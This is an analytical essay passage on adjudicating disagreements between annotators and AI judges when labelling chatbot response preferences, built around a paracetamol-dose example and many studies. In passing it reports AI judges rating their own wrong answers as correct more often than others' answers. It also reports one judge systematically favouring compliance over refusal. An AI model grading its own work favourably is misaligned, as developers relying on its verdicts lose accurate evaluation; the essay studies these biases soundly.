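When annotators differ in skill, a majority can also be less accurate than the most skilled annotator alone. If a pharmacist is right 95% of the time on dosage questions and the developer adds two annotators who are right 60% of the time, an equal vote among the three is right only about 82% of the time. Matching the pharmacist would take fifteen independent annotators who are each right 70% of the time. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy calls such differences in competence the main threat to the idea that larger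 groups decide better.

### Weighing votes without an answer key

If the developer knew who was reliable, it could give those people's votes more weight. Dawid and Skene (1979), in *Maximum Likelihood Estimation of Observer Error‐Rates Using the EM Algorithm*, showed how to estimate reliability without knowing the right answers. Their data came from anaesthetists who had rated the health of 45 patients before surgery on a four-point scale. For preference labels, the procedure goes like this:

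1. Take the majority label on each pair as a provisional truth.
2. Compare each annotator's labels with it, and estimate how often that person chooses "long" when the long answer is better and when the short answer is better.
3. Use these error rates, and the overall share of pairs on which each kind of answer wins, to recalculate the probability that the long answer is better on each pair.
4. Go back to step 2 with the new probabilities, and repeat until the numbers settle.

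Suppose that the procedure has converged and that the long answer is better in half of all pairs. Annotator A is right 90% of the time, whichever answer is better. B and C choose the long answer 95% of the time when it is better and 70% of the time when it is worse. On a new pair, A chooses the short answer and B and C choose the long one. The probability that the short answer is better and the annotators vote this way is 0.5 × 0.9 × 0.7 × 0.7, or about 0.22. The corresponding probability for the long answer is 0.5 × 0.1 × 0.95 × 0.95, or about 0.045. The model therefore gives the short answer an 83% chance of being better, although it lost the vote 2–1. B and C choose long answers so often that their votes for them carry little information.

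The model assumes that each item has a true label. Pullin, Gurrin and Vukcevic (2023), in *Statistical Models for Repeated Categorical Ratings*, aim to estimate this label only "to the extent that this is meaningful and well-defined". If neither answer in a pair is better, the model will still produce a probability that one is. *EmoS* (2026) applied the model to labels of people's emotions. It classed the 9.4% of clips with a probability below 0.8 as "Low-Quality / Hard", even though it attributed them to subjectivity in how people perceive emotion. "Low-Quality" is a strange label for a clip that three attentive people interpreted in three different ways.

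The model also inherits two of Condorcet's assumptions. One is that the annotators are mostly right. The votes alone can't establish this, because the model fits them equally well if every label is reversed and the annotators are mostly wrong. Pullin and colleagues use a weak prior belief that raters are right 60% of the time. *Empirical Study on the Characteristics and Evolution of AI-usage in GitHub Repositories* (2026) instead started the estimation from 400 human labels that it treated as correct.

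The other inherited assumption is that annotators' errors are independent given the true label. In a master's thesis on models of this family, Torrance (1994) found that they usually underestimate the error rates of raters who err together and overestimate those of independent raters. If four annotators miss the twelve tablets on pair after pair, they will keep agreeing with one another, and the model may estimate a higher error rate for the pharmacist than for them.

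The standard model has no term for item difficulty, as *Variance-Aware LLM Annotation for Strategy Research* (2026) points out, so it cannot learn that an annotator is reliable on everything except doses. It also needs the same people to label many items, so a developer who sends each disputed pair to five new people cannot use it. In *AGORA*, Ahn (2026) found that with five AI judges rating 1,600 news summaries, the model's scores correlated with human ratings at 0.555, against 0.521 for a plain average. On samples of 50 summaries, the gap nearly disappeared (0.529 against 0.526).

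### When only a minority knows

Sometimes most people are wrong, but their guesses about how others will answer reveal the error. Prelec, Seung and McCoy (2017), in *A solution to the single-question crowd wisdom problem*, asked people whether Philadelphia is the capital of Pennsylvania. Most answered yes, because it is a large, famous city. Those who answered no probably knew that the capital is Harrisburg. Weighting the votes by confidence didn't help, since both groups were about equally confident.

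Everyone also predicted how others would answer. People who said yes expected nearly everyone to agree with them, while people who said no expected to be in the minority. So on average, people predicted more yes votes than there were. The "surprisingly popular" rule picks the answer that gets more votes than people predicted, which here is no.

The reasoning behind it uses two possible worlds. Suppose 90% of people would answer "yes" if Philadelphia were the capital, and 60% answer "yes" when it isn't. People know these two rates but not which world they are in, so they predict that between 60% and 90% will answer "yes". The actual share is 60%, below the average prediction, so "no" is more common than people predicted. A simple majority would answer "yes" in both worlds.

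Over 490 questions, the rule made 21.3% fewer errors than a majority vote. The reduction was 48% on state capitals but only 14% on general knowledge. The rule can only draw on what the respondents know, so it can't identify the paracetamol limit if nobody on the panel knows it.

Prelec and colleagues suggest using the rule for panel decisions about artistic merit, but their study of art asked people to estimate the market price of 90 works. Unlike merit, a price can be checked, and this difference matters for preference labels. Suppose 60 of 100 annotators prefer the long paracetamol answer and expect 90% of people to agree, while the other 40 prefer the short one and expect 65% to prefer the long. The average prediction for the long answer is 80%, so the short answer is surprisingly popular. If the 40 know about the dose, the rule has picked the right answer. But the same numbers could come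 from two answers with the correct dose and different tones, if people who like a warm tone overestimate how many others do. The rule would still choose the short answer, even though its supporters know nothing that the others don't.

### Evidence about a fact, or a poll

A majority can be evidence about a fact that any one annotator may get wrong. It can also be a poll that shows the developer what each annotator wants. A poll also estimates a fact, the share of the population that prefers each answer, but a voter in the minority hasn't made a mistake. Researchers often don't say which they mean. *Wisdom of the LLM Crowd* (2026) took the majority of three crowd workers as ground truth for types of harmful election posts, and one of its categories was satire. If two workers find a post satirical and one doesn't, the third may have missed the joke or may define satire differently.

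A 3–2 split is weak evidence that the majority is right, whether or not the developer knows how competent the annotators are. List (2004) shows in *On the significance of the absolute margin* that if the two options start out equally likely and the voters are equally competent, the chance that the majority is right depends only on the voters' competence and the margin between the sides. A 3–2 vote therefore counts the same as a single vote. With annotators who are right 70% of the time, it is 70% likely to be correct, whereas a 5–0 vote is 98.6% likely to be. Romeijn and Atkinson found in *A Condorcet Jury Theorem for Unknown Juror Competence* that the size of the group also matters if the annotators' competence is unknown. A close vote in a large group is then weaker evidence than a close vote in a small one, because it suggests that the voters were close to guessing.

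If three of five annotators prefer the long answer, the 95% confidence interval for the share of the population that prefers it runs from about 15% to 95%. Even if 60% of users prefer it, a majority of five will choose the short answer 31.7% of the time. To estimate the share to within ten percentage points, a developer needs about 100 people per pair, which is far more than anyone is likely to pay for on every dispute.

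A larger sample doesn't help if it comes from the wrong population. Five hundred young crowd workers may give a precise estimate of what young crowd workers like but a poor estimate of what users in general like. *Evaluating how LLM annotations represent diverse views on contentious topics* (2025) adds that majority labels can systematically under-represent minority annotators. If 30% of users want short, plain answers and are always outvoted 70–30, their preference disappears from the labels and from any reward model trained on them.

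Kraus and Kroll (2025), in *Maximizing Signal in Human-Model Preference Alignment*, selected their annotators more carefully than most. They had to choose between two filters that block unsuitable questions to a workplace chatbot, so they sampled 50 questions that the stricter filter had flagged and the other had let through. They recruited participants to resemble the chatbot's users in age, education, country and gender, and asked them whether the questions required a subjective or value-based response. They kept 80 participants after an attention check, which gave about 16 answers per question. Agreement was low, with a Krippendorff's alpha of 0.21, but the answers to most of the questions leaned towards "yes", so the researchers chose the stricter filter.

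The sampling was good, but the participants only said whether a question called for an opinion, not whether they wanted the chatbot to refuse it. Plenty of people might want a chatbot to answer some questions of opinion, so the poll doesn't support a decision about which questions it should refuse.

### Two votes on the paracetamol pair

If five annotators split 3–2 for the long paracetamol answer, the developer can't tell how many of the three noticed the twelve tablets. The vote is poor evidence about the dose, because nobody asked them about the dose. It is also a poor measure of what the annotators prefer, because some of them may have misread the answer they chose.

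It would be better for the developer to ask two separate questions. The first is whether either answer gives a wrong daily limit, and the developer lets the annotators look up the limit. With the packet leaflet in front of them, most people should do far better than chance, so a majority can outvote an annotator who misreads it. A pharmacist could answer this question alone, and the extra votes mainly guard against carelessness.

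The developer then corrects the long answer to eight tablets and asks people who would use a chatbot for back pain which answer they prefer. The sample should include older people and people who already take other medicines, who may care more about a clear limit than about sympathy. If 60 out of 100 choose the long answer, the developer has a reasonable estimate of which of two safe answers these users prefer. The result can't justify a gold label for the original pair, in which the long answer said twelve tablets.

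## The case for a stronger model as adjudicator

A majority of annotators cannot supply a fact that none of them knows, and few pharmacists have time to read thousands of pairs, so some people favour a stronger model as adjudicator. A capable model with a search tool can open the paracetamol leaflet, compare every number in both answers with it, and check the advice about heat packs and bladder control. It can check the last pair in a batch as thoroughly as the first. A model that reads every sentence should also avoid the kind of oversight that Thakur and colleagues found in human judges.

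Defenders of this view also point out that the developer can rarely hire the best pharmacist in the country and has to choose from those who are available. On some tasks, a model may already know more than the person hired. A model's judgments are also easier to repeat. The developer can reverse the order of the responses or change the instructions, then run the same model again with no memory of its earlier verdict, which nobody can do with a person.

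A model that doesn't get tired can still be inconsistent. In *LLMAdBench*, Ai, Liu and colleagues (2026) asked eight leading models, including GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.6, to compare chatbot responses that differed mainly in where an advertisement appeared. When they swapped the order of the two responses, even the most consistent model failed to give a matching verdict about 24% of the time. Many of these pairs must have been close, so some inconsistency is understandable. Still, a developer who uses a model to settle disputes should have it judge each pair in both orders and count the dispute as unresolved if the verdict changes.

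### Raters who saw GPT-4's reasons

A 2023 experiment seems to directly support letting the model decide. In *Judging LLM-as-a-Judge with MT-Bench and Chatbot Arena*, Zheng, Chiang and colleagues compared GPT-4's choices between pairs of chatbot answers with people's choices. When a rater disagreed with GPT-4, the researchers showed the rater GPT-4's judgement and asked whether it was reasonable. Raters called it reasonable in 75% of these cases and were willing to change their own choice in 34%.

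Out of 100 disagreements, the rater would have changed their choice in 34. If all of those raters also found GPT-4's judgement reasonable, another 41 found it reasonable but kept their original choice. Raters can find a judgement reasonable without agreeing with it, since people with different tastes can find each other's preferences reasonable. A developer who let GPT-4 decide all 100 cases would overrule 66 raters who had seen its reasoning and were not convinced.

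It is hard to tell why the 34 would have switched. Some may have missed a wrong step in a calculation until GPT-4 pointed it out. Others may have been persuaded by a fluent, confident paragraph, and some might have changed their minds without any argument. In *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling*, nearly a third of people's choices changed after three days with nobody arguing for the other side. The tasks were different and that sample was small, but it is not clear that 34% is more than the share who would have switched without seeing GPT-4's argument.

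The study also never showed raters who had agreed with GPT-4 a case for the other response, so anyone who changed their mind had to move towards GPT-4. A fairer experiment would use pairs with a known correct answer and show each rater an argument for a randomly chosen side, with all arguments written by the same model at the same length. If raters switched to the correct response 40% of the time and to the wrong one 5% of the time, the arguments would mostly be helping them see errors. If the rates were 40% and 35%, the arguments would mostly be persuading them, whichever response was correct. A control group would look at the pairs again without an argument, to show how many people change their minds unprompted.

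This control needs a known correct answer, so it can't show whether a switch was an improvement when the two responses differ only in tone. It could still show how easily a model's argument persuades people to switch, which matters if the developer plans to count their revised choices as human preferences.

### Answering the question before judging it

People can accept a model's verdict whether or not it is right. *No Free Labels* (Krumdick, Lovering and colleagues, 2025, revised 2026) tested whether models' verdicts are right on questions with definite answers. Finance professionals wrote 160 questions on business and finance, each with a worked solution, which took roughly an hour per question. The researchers added 40 maths and reasoning questions from MT-Bench. Six language models answered all 200 questions, and three people marked each answer as correct or incorrect, with the professionals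 marking the finance answers. The researchers dropped the 14% of answers on which the markers reached no clear verdict.

The researchers then built 604 pairs, each with one correct and one incorrect response, and asked five of the same models to pick the correct one. Each judge saw every pair in both orders, and a changed verdict counted as a tie. In one condition the judge saw only the question and the two responses. In another it also saw its own answer to the question as a reference, and in a third it saw the human-written solution. Because the judges had also answered the questions themselves, the researchers could separate the questions each judge had got right from those it had got wrong. The figures below are Cohen's kappas with the human verdicts for three of the five judges:

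| Judge | Answered the question correctly itself? | No reference | Its own answer | Human-written solution |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | Yes | 0.78 | 0.86 | 0.92 |
| GPT-4o | No | 0.30 | 0.16 | 0.83 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | Yes | 0.79 | 0.86 | 0.93 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | No | 0.39 | 0.35 | 0.92 |
| Phi-4 | Yes | 0.67 | 0.88 | 0.91 |
| Phi-4 | No | −0.08 | −0.08 | 0.75 |

Without a reference, GPT-4o judged responses well on questions it could answer and badly on questions it could not. Using its own answer as the reference made its judgments worse on the second group, presumably because it was now comparing both responses with a wrong answer. The second group was sizable, since GPT-4o got only 68.1% of the finance questions right. Using the human-written solution as the reference closed most of the gap between the two groups.

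The solution helped because it was correct, and who had written it mattered much less. On questions that GPT-4o had answered correctly, the five judges' overall kappa was 0.69 with a human-written solution and 0.61 with GPT-4o's own answer, which experts had confirmed. Kappa was 0.46 without a reference and 0.21 with a solution that people had deliberately altered to be wrong. Wrong references are a real risk. Krumdick and colleagues checked the reference answers that GPT-4 had written for the 40 MT-Bench questions and found 15 that were wrong or reached the right result by invalid reasoning.

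The design favors the judges that were given the human solution, because the people who marked the finance answers had the same solution. If it had contained a mistake, judge and marker would probably both have repeated it and still agreed. This is harmless as long as the solutions are right, but it makes checking the solutions more important than checking the judge.

A model can therefore settle which response is correct only when it can establish the answer by working it out, looking it up or getting it from someone else. Greater general ability helps only by letting a model do this more often. Qwen 2.5 7B, a small model, judged better with a human-written solution than GPT-4o did without one.

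All five judges date from 2024 or earlier, and the JudgeBench results of Norman and colleagues show that newer judges are much better at identifying correct answers. So a current model probably meets the condition on far more disputes than GPT-4o did. But disputed items are not a random sample of questions. If the first judge tends to go wrong on questions it can't answer, disputes will be concentrated on those questions, and the adjudicator will be useful only to the extent that it can answer them.

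Without the correct answers, a developer can't tell which questions the adjudicator can answer. The developer can still estimate how often the model is right by having an expert answer a random sample of the disputed prompts, then having the model answer the same prompts before it sees either response. If the model gets 97 out of 100 right, the developer has some reason to trust it on the rest. If it gets 70 right, an expert should supply or verify the answers. This is less work than it sounds, because one verified answer can be used for every pair of responses to the same prompt. For the paracetamol question, the expert would only have to supply the line from the leaflet that gives the daily limit.

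### A relative as the third party

When a human and an AI judge disagree, the developer wants an adjudicator whose mistakes don't correlate with either one's. Another language model will often share the AI judge's mistakes, particularly if it comes from the same family. Related models usually share much of their training data and may have learned from some of the same preference labels, so they are likely to have similar gaps in knowledge and to rate the same kinds of answers highly.

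A made-up example shows how much this matters. Suppose an AI judge is right on 80% of 1,000 pairs and an annotator is right on 75%, and their errors are independent. They disagree on 350 pairs, of which the judge is right on 200 and the annotator on 150. The developer can choose between two adjudicators that are each right on 84% of all pairs. One makes errors independent of both the judge's and the annotator's. The other is related to the judge, and is right on 95% of the pairs the judge gets right but only 40% of those the judge gets wrong.

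| | Independent adjudicator | Related adjudicator |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy on all 1,000 pairs | 84% | 84% |
| Sides with the judge when the judge is right | 168 of 200 | 190 of 200 |
| Sides with the annotator when the annotator is right | 126 of 150 | 60 of 150 |
| Accuracy on the disputed pairs | 84% | 71% |
| Judge's apparent accuracy after adjudication | 84% | 93% |

The related adjudicator is as accurate overall as the other one, but it discards 90 of the 150 pairs on which the human was right and makes the judge look 93% accurate when the true figure is 80%. A developer who compared only overall accuracy would miss this, because the related adjudicator does better on the pairs the judge gets right and worse on the pairs the judge gets wrong, and the two differences cancel out.

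Some evidence suggests that models favour their own answers. Krumdick and colleagues also had models mark single answers as correct or incorrect. On average, the models marked their own wrong answers as correct more often than other models' wrong answers, and the gap was especially large when the judge had no reference answer or only its own. This is a problem whenever the adjudicator, or a closely related model, wrote one of the two disputed responses.

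*LitReview Arena* (Zhao, Chen and colleagues, 2026) provides a smaller hint. Researchers with experience of writing AI papers compared literature reviews by nine AI systems and by humans, and Qwen3-235B judged a sample of the same comparisons. For overall usefulness, the model's ranking of the nine AI systems differed from the experts' by only two swaps of adjacent systems. Both swaps moved a Qwen system up, but the experts had rated the two systems almost level in each case, so this could easily be chance.

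Experts ranked the human drafts first, and the AI systems won only 23.0% of the matches against them that had a winner. But the Qwen judge ranked the human drafts eighth out of ten. If a developer had used that judge to settle a dispute between a human's review and a machine's, it would usually have chosen the machine's.

### Panels that agree with one another

A panel of models from different developers avoids relying on one model family, but Condorcet's theorem applies to the panel only if the models' errors are independent. Several studies suggest that models share preferences that experts do not have.

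Experts and models often disagreed in earlier work. Szymanski, Ziems and colleagues (2024), in *Limitations of the LLM-as-a-Judge Approach for Evaluating LLM Outputs*, asked ten dietitians and ten clinical psychologists to compare pairs of responses in their own fields. On overall preference, the dietitians agreed with the AI judges 68% of the time and the psychologists 64%. Those figures can't show whether different judges tended to disagree with the experts on the same pairs, because that requires comparing the judges with each other as well.

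Alali, Ocampo and Ceolin (2026), in *Evaluating LLMs as Judges of Counterspeech Quality Against Online Hate Speech*, compared a model's agreement with other models to its agreement with experts. Twelve open-weight models chose between pairs of human-written replies challenging the same hateful post, based on qualities such as coherence and relevance. One of them, OLMo 2 32B, had an average kappa of 0.390 with the other eleven models and 0.107 with the experts. The gaps were widest on suitableness, meaning whether someone could post the reply without editing it. On that quality, OLMo 2's kappa reached 0.746 with Qwen 2.5 72B but was about zero with the experts.

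Part of this gap probably comes from how the researchers built the expert labels. The experts rated each reply separately, and Alali and colleagues turned the ratings into choices, which made about half of the pairs ties. Models that see two replies side by side may be less inclined to call a tie, and they would then agree with each other more than with the experts even if everyone had the same taste. Applying the same conversion to Qwen 2.5 72B's ratings raised its kappa with the experts on coherence from 0.245 to 0.353. When the models rated replies one at a time, OLMo 2's average agreement with the other models was also much lower, at 0.118, compared with 0.056 with the experts. The models are fairly old, so the size of the gap is weak evidence about current ones.

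Zhao and colleagues found a similar pattern with experts who did compare drafts directly. Qwen3-235B and DeepSeek-V3.2 agreed with each other on 74% to 78% of judgements, depending on the quality being judged, while Qwen3-235B matched the experts on 55% to 62%. These figures are not quite comparable, because Qwen3-235B got half credit whenever the experts had called a tie or rejected both drafts. The researchers argue that the experts agreed with one another more than the models did on a review's structure and its research suggestions, but their figures show the opposite (64% for experts against 75% for models on structure, and 56% against 74% on suggestions). On overall usefulness, though, the experts agreed with one another 86% of the time and with Qwen3-235B only 61% of the time, so disagreement among the experts can't fully explain that gap.

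Stronger models did considerably better on this task. The researchers also compared each judge's ranking of the systems with the experts' ranking, using a rank correlation that is 1 when the orders are identical. For overall usefulness, the correlation was 0.467 with Qwen3-235B, 0.770 with GPT-5.4 and 0.809 with Claude Sonnet 4.5. When the judges also saw examples of expert decisions on similar reviews, along with research gaps taken from expert-written drafts, it rose to 0.952 for GPT-5.4 and 0.976 for Claude Sonnet 4.5. A better model or a few expert examples can therefore reduce at least some of the shared preference. However, an adjudicator has to decide individual pairs, and a ranking of ten systems can be correct even when many individual verdicts are wrong.

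Ai and colleagues tested eight newer models, and pooling them did not help. Each verdict could favor either response or be a tie. The best single model matched the human verdict on only 48.1% of comparisons when the advertisement carried a "sponsored" label and 50.3% when it did not. A majority vote of all eight matched it on 47.9% and 50.4%. If the models' errors had been independent, the vote should have cancelled many of them out. Pairs of models gave the same verdict, on average, on 65.0% of comparisons with the label and 62.8% without it.

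The models' shared taste showed when the advertisement had no label. People most liked it late in the response but not at the very end, whereas seven of the eight models most favoured the end. GPT-5.4, Claude Opus 4.6, Gemini 3.1 Pro, Grok 4.1 and Kimi K3, from five different developers, agreed with one another more than with the other three models, so choosing models from different companies does not make them independent.

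These humans were students and researchers, not experts, and where an advertisement should go is largely a matter of taste, so it would be odd to call the models wrong for preferring the end. But the models predicted these readers' preferences poorly, and much of what they missed could be learned. Qwen3-8B, a far smaller model, matched 50.5% and 55.8% of the human verdicts after training on human choices about other conversations in the same study. If the disputed question is what users want, a small model trained on users' choices may be a better adjudicator than a large one that has never seen them.

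### What unanimity is worth

A panel can still be useful if the developer tracks when its members disagree. In *Don't Count the Edits, Judge by the Outcome Alone*, Ryu, Jo and colleagues (2026) had GPT-4.1-mini, Claude Haiku 4.5 and Grok 4.3 independently choose the better of two corrections of an ungrammatical sentence. They kept only the pairs on which all three models agreed, which left 2,400 preference pairs for training. Labels from a unanimous panel reportedly matched the human consensus in 77.4% of cases, compared with 57.9% for labels from a split panel.

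The filter clearly separates better labels from worse ones, much as the ensemble's confidence did for Nahum and colleagues. Split panels did little better than chance, so it makes sense to send those pairs to a person. But more than one in five unanimous labels went against the human consensus, which is a high error rate for labels that nobody would otherwise recheck.

Three independent judges who are each right 70% of the time would be right in about 93% of their unanimous verdicts (0.343 / (0.343 + 0.027)). A figure of 77.4% could mean that the three models share errors or that each is weak at this task. Independent judges who are each right 60% of the time would be right in 77% of their unanimous verdicts and 60% of their split ones, which is close to both figures. The rate of unanimity helps distinguish these explanations. Independent judges that weak would all agree on only 28% of pairs.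 If the three models agreed much more often than that, either something other than the right answer would have to be making them agree, or the pairs would have to vary greatly in difficulty.

Grammar also suits this filter better than most preference questions, because many corrections are plainly right or wrong. On the counterspeech or advertising pairs, a unanimous panel might reflect only its members' shared taste. If the first AI judge is similar to the panel, its label will usually match the panel's, so unanimity against the human annotator is weaker evidence than three independent votes would be. A developer can measure this by having experts check some of the pairs where the panel unanimously overruled a human, without telling them what the panel chose.

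None of these studies gave a frontier model a dispute between two experts and checked its decision. Zhao and colleagues compared models' choices with those of experts, and Ai and colleagues compared them with those of ordinary readers. A direct test could start with pairs on which two experts disagreed until one of them found a decisive error and they agreed on an answer. The model would see each pair without the experts' labels or reasons. If it picked the answer they agreed on and identified the same error, it would be doing the part of an adjudicator's job that can be checked. Pairs on which the experts never agreed would have to be excluded from the score, because there would be no agreed answer to compare with the model's choice.

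## The case that many disputes have no correct answer

Careful people sometimes understand the same two responses and still prefer different ones. If this happens often, many disputes have no correct answer, and the choice of adjudicator matters less than it seems. An expert, a majority or a stronger model could still produce a gold label for such a pair, but the label would only record that adjudicator's preference.

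Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2024) studied why annotators disagree in *Diverging Preferences*. This had been difficult with public datasets because each pair of responses had either a single annotator or a single label that merged several people's choices. With help from the creators of two datasets, MultiPref and HelpSteer2, the researchers released the individual labels. The published version of HelpSteer2 had left out the pairs with high disagreement.

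In MultiPref, four people judged each of about 10,000 pairs of responses, choosing a winner or a tie and marking any winner as slightly or significantly better. In HelpSteer2, which has about 12,000 pairs, three to five people scored each response from 1 to 5 for helpfulness. Researchers treated a one-point gap between a person's two scores as a slight preference and a larger gap as a significant one. They called a pair diverging if people preferred different responses and at least one of those preferences was significant. By this rule, 39% of MultiPref pairs and 24% of HelpSteer2 pairs diverged.

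### Ten causes of disagreement

The researchers read 100 diverging pairs from each dataset and listed ten causes of divergence. A pair can have more than one, so the columns add up to more than 100%.

| Cause | Example | MultiPref | HelpSteer2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unclear task | Asked to pretend to be a database server, one response describes a server and the other acts as one | 20% | 22% |
| Verbosity | 356 words or 53 on whether gold or silver makes a better gift | 38% | 44% |
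| Format | A numbered list or headings to compare two styles of hot pot | 20% | 32% |
| Aesthetic taste | Two recipes for refried beans in nonsense verse | 14% | 22% |
| Complexity | Two explanations of Schrödinger's cat, one more technical | 10% | 10% |
| Safety | Whether to list ways of physically disciplining a pet | 16% | 0% |
| Capabilities | Whether to attempt a sum with garbled spelling | 4% | 4% |
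| Complying or refusing | Ideas for a video game about overthrowing the US government | 5% | 4% |
| Two kinds of refusal | Two ways of rejecting a loaded question about an ethnic group | 20% | 0% |
| Errors in the responses | Two doubtful answers to a question about number theory | 14% | 24% |

Verbosity is the most common cause of disagreement in both datasets, and errors play a part in only about a seventh to a quarter of the diverging pairs. Zhang and colleagues conclude that most disagreements come from individual taste, not mistakes. If they are right, an expert called in to settle a typical diverging pair would have little to correct, and subject knowledge would not tell them whether the reader wants headings.

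The causes of disagreement are also partly a matter of opinion, since the researchers who wrote the list of causes often disagreed about which ones applied. Three of them labelled 50 new pairs from each dataset. Their kappas were 0.59 and 0.58 when only identical sets of causes counted as agreement. Krippendorff's alpha, which gave credit for partial overlap, was 0.68 and 0.62.

The row for errors also mixes correctness errors with value disagreements. The paracetamol pair would belong there whether the dispute is about correctness or values, and it would probably also belong under verbosity, since one answer is much longer.

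Zhang and colleagues also mention earlier work in which people's ratings of a response's correctness matched their ratings of its overall quality almost perfectly. That is hard to reconcile with the idea that disagreements about quality are mostly about style. People may tend to call a response correct because they like it, or errors may cause more of these disagreements than a reader can tell from the responses.

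### Reward models on divided pairs

If a pair has no correct answer, a reward model should give its two responses similar scores. Zhang and colleagues tested this with reward models built on Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a small model from 2024, using the standard training loss. They trained one version on the majority label for each pair and another on every annotator's label separately. They then measured the probability that each model gave to the response it preferred, on pairs it had not seen in training:

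| Test pairs | MultiPref, majority labels | MultiPref, all labels | HelpSteer2, majority labels | HelpSteer2, all labels |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody opposed the majority's choice | 0.786 | 0.669 | 0.751 | 0.718 |
| Most annotators called a tie | 0.663 | 0.580 | 0.673 | 0.631 |
| Diverging | 0.798 | 0.663 | 0.722 | 0.678 |
| Diverging, with significant preferences on both sides | 0.820 | 0.690 | 0.731 | 0.694 |

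The models were almost as decisive on diverging pairs as on agreed ones, and on MultiPref the model trained on majority labels was slightly more decisive on the diverging pairs. This is expected with majority labels, because a 3–1 vote and a 4–0 vote give the model the same winner. More surprisingly, training on every label didn't help, because it lowered the model's confidence by a similar amount on both kinds of pairs.

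The model has learned roughly how often people disagree but not which pairs they disagree about. It gives a probability of only 0.669 to pairs on which nobody opposed the majority, where the figure should be close to 1. It gives diverging pairs almost the same probability, 0.663, which is reasonable there because the right figure would be about 0.75 if three out of four annotators preferred the long answer and 0.5 if they split evenly.

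The researchers also used AUROC to measure how well a model's scores separate diverging pairs from agreed ones. AUROC is the chance that a method rates a random diverging pair as more divided than a random agreed one. The models in the table scored between 0.438 and 0.489, slightly worse than the 0.5 expected from guessing.

A reward model that predicts a spread as well as an average did better. It treats each response's reward as a bell curve, so the difference between two rewards is also a bell curve. Differences of less than 0.5 either way count as ties, differences from 0.5 to 1.5 as slight preferences, and larger ones as significant preferences. Training fits the curves to the shares of annotators who gave each label.

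Suppose the long answer's average reward is 0.5 higher than the short one's. If the difference has a standard deviation of 0.5, the model predicts that about 48% of people will call a tie, another 48% will slightly prefer the long answer, and hardly anyone will have a strong preference. If the standard deviation is 2, it predicts that 31% will significantly prefer the long answer and 16% will significantly prefer the short one. A standard reward model keeps only the average, so it would not distinguish the two cases.

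On MultiPref, this model predicted annotators' choices about as accurately as the standard one trained on majority labels (66.4% against 66.3%), and it raised the AUROC for identifying divided pairs from 0.458 to 0.615. On HelpSteer2, that AUROC rose from 0.482 to 0.582. A developer who relied on the model to find divided pairs would still miss many of them.

### From divided annotators to disputes with a judge

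All the disagreements in these datasets are between humans, whereas a disputed item is a disagreement between one human and an AI judge. The researchers also gave the pairs to an AI judge, which usually chose a winner even when people disagreed. It chose one on 73.8% of the diverging MultiPref pairs, compared with 73.1% of the agreed ones, and on 57.3% of the diverging HelpSteer2 pairs, compared with 64.6% of the agreed ones.

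A good judge will often disagree with an annotator when neither is wrong. Suppose annotators split evenly on 300 of 1,000 pairs and agree on the other 700, and the judge always names a winner. If the developer asks one annotator per pair, the judge will contradict that person on about 150 of the divided pairs, whichever responses it chooses. If it matches the annotators on 90% of the agreed pairs, it will contradict them on another 70. More than two thirds of the disputes would then come from divided pairs, and asking a different annotator could have avoided each of those.

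The list of causes applies less well here, because a judge can differ from people for its own reasons, such as a preference for whichever response comes first. It may also favor one side of a question that divides people. When annotators were split between a response that complied with a request and one that refused, the judge preferred compliance 68% of the time and refusal 18% of the time. When both responses refused, it tended to prefer the one that urged the user to seek professional help. When the judge and a human disagree over a refusal, the human will therefore often be the one who wanted the model to refuse. A developer who always sided with this judge would make the model more compliant without anyone having decided that it should be.

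Newer judges may have different biases about refusals. They are also better at spotting correct answers, but this doesn't help when both responses are acceptable. The eight recent models that Ai and colleagues tested still agreed with readers on where to put an advertisement only about half the time.

### What a split can reveal

Some researchers object to treating disagreement as a fault in the labels. Aroyo and Welty (2015), in *Truth Is a Lie*, asked people which relation a sentence expressed between two medical terms. Everyone chose "treats" for a sentence that called antibiotics the first-line treatment for typhus. Another sentence said that when antibiotics were scarce, people used DDT against the insects that carry typhus. Some chose "treats" for this sentence and others chose "prevents", because it only hints at what antibiotics do. A majority label would have made the two sentences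 look equally clear.

According to Aroyo and Welty, workers can disagree because a sentence is vague, the categories are badly drawn, or a worker is careless. To find careless workers, they set aside the least clear sentences and flag anyone who regularly disagrees with the crowd and doesn't generally agree with any other individual either. This test would catch someone who clicks at random but not a group of people who share an unusual reading. Applied to preferences, it would keep a minority who consistently like short answers. It requires many labels, though, because in their experiments the pattern of answers became stable only with about 15 workers per sentence.

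Plank (2022), in *The "Problem" of Human Label Variation*, prefers "variation" to "disagreement" because "disagreement" implies that two views cannot both hold. For example, if someone asks whether everything is okay and the reply is "I'm just mad at my agent", the reply can sensibly be read as either yes or no. Plank reserves "error" for differences caused by things like lapses of attention. She also warns against dropping items on which people disagree, since earlier experiments found that models trained only on high-agreement items can perform worse.

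Response preferences leave a lot of room for disagreement. In *Beyond the Binary*, Padmakumar, Jin and colleagues (2024) trace it to two sources: some prompts have several good answers, and some responses are so alike that people can hardly tell them apart. In the second case, an annotator who is forced to choose may not be expressing a taste. Kapania, Posada and colleagues (2026) reviewed annotation research from 2020 to 2025 and described a "consensus trap", in which researchers treat human disagreement as technical noise.

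The strongest versions of this argument go too far. Aroyo and Welty claim that outside mathematics "truth is entirely relative" and depends mostly on agreement. But the safe limit for paracetamol depends on what the drug does to the liver, and it would be the same even if every annotator believed twelve tablets were safe.

In *Every Ground Truth is a Human Construction, not an Objective Truth*, Högberg, Johnson and Wagstaff (2026) make a more careful case about datasets. One example is a popular dataset that labels mushrooms "edible" or "poisonous". Its creators put mushrooms of unknown edibility in the poisonous class, and the dataset no longer shows which ones those were. The label "poisonous" therefore partly reflects their decision, even though whether a particular mushroom would kill someone is a matter of fact. A preference label for the paracetamol pair similarly combines a fact about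 the dose with somebody's choice of how much that fact should count.

### Carelessness can look like diversity

The most serious objection is that tired annotators and vague instructions also produce split votes. Suppose every pair had a correct answer, and each annotator independently got it wrong 10% of the time. At least one annotator would dissent on 34% of pairs with four annotators, and on 27% with three. Those shares are close to the 39% and 24% that Zhang and colleagues found. Such errors alone are unlikely to explain their data, because a 10% error rate on evenly balanced choices would give a kappa of about 0.64, and they report weighted kappas of 0.27 and 0.39. The comparison is rough, since their kappas also reflect ties and the strength of preferences. Still, the share of divided pairs is weak evidence that people want different things.

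The list of causes doesn't fully resolve this objection. It includes errors in the responses but not inattentive annotators. A careless click leaves no trace in the text, and almost any two responses differ in length or format, so someone who later looks for a reason for the disagreement will probably find one.

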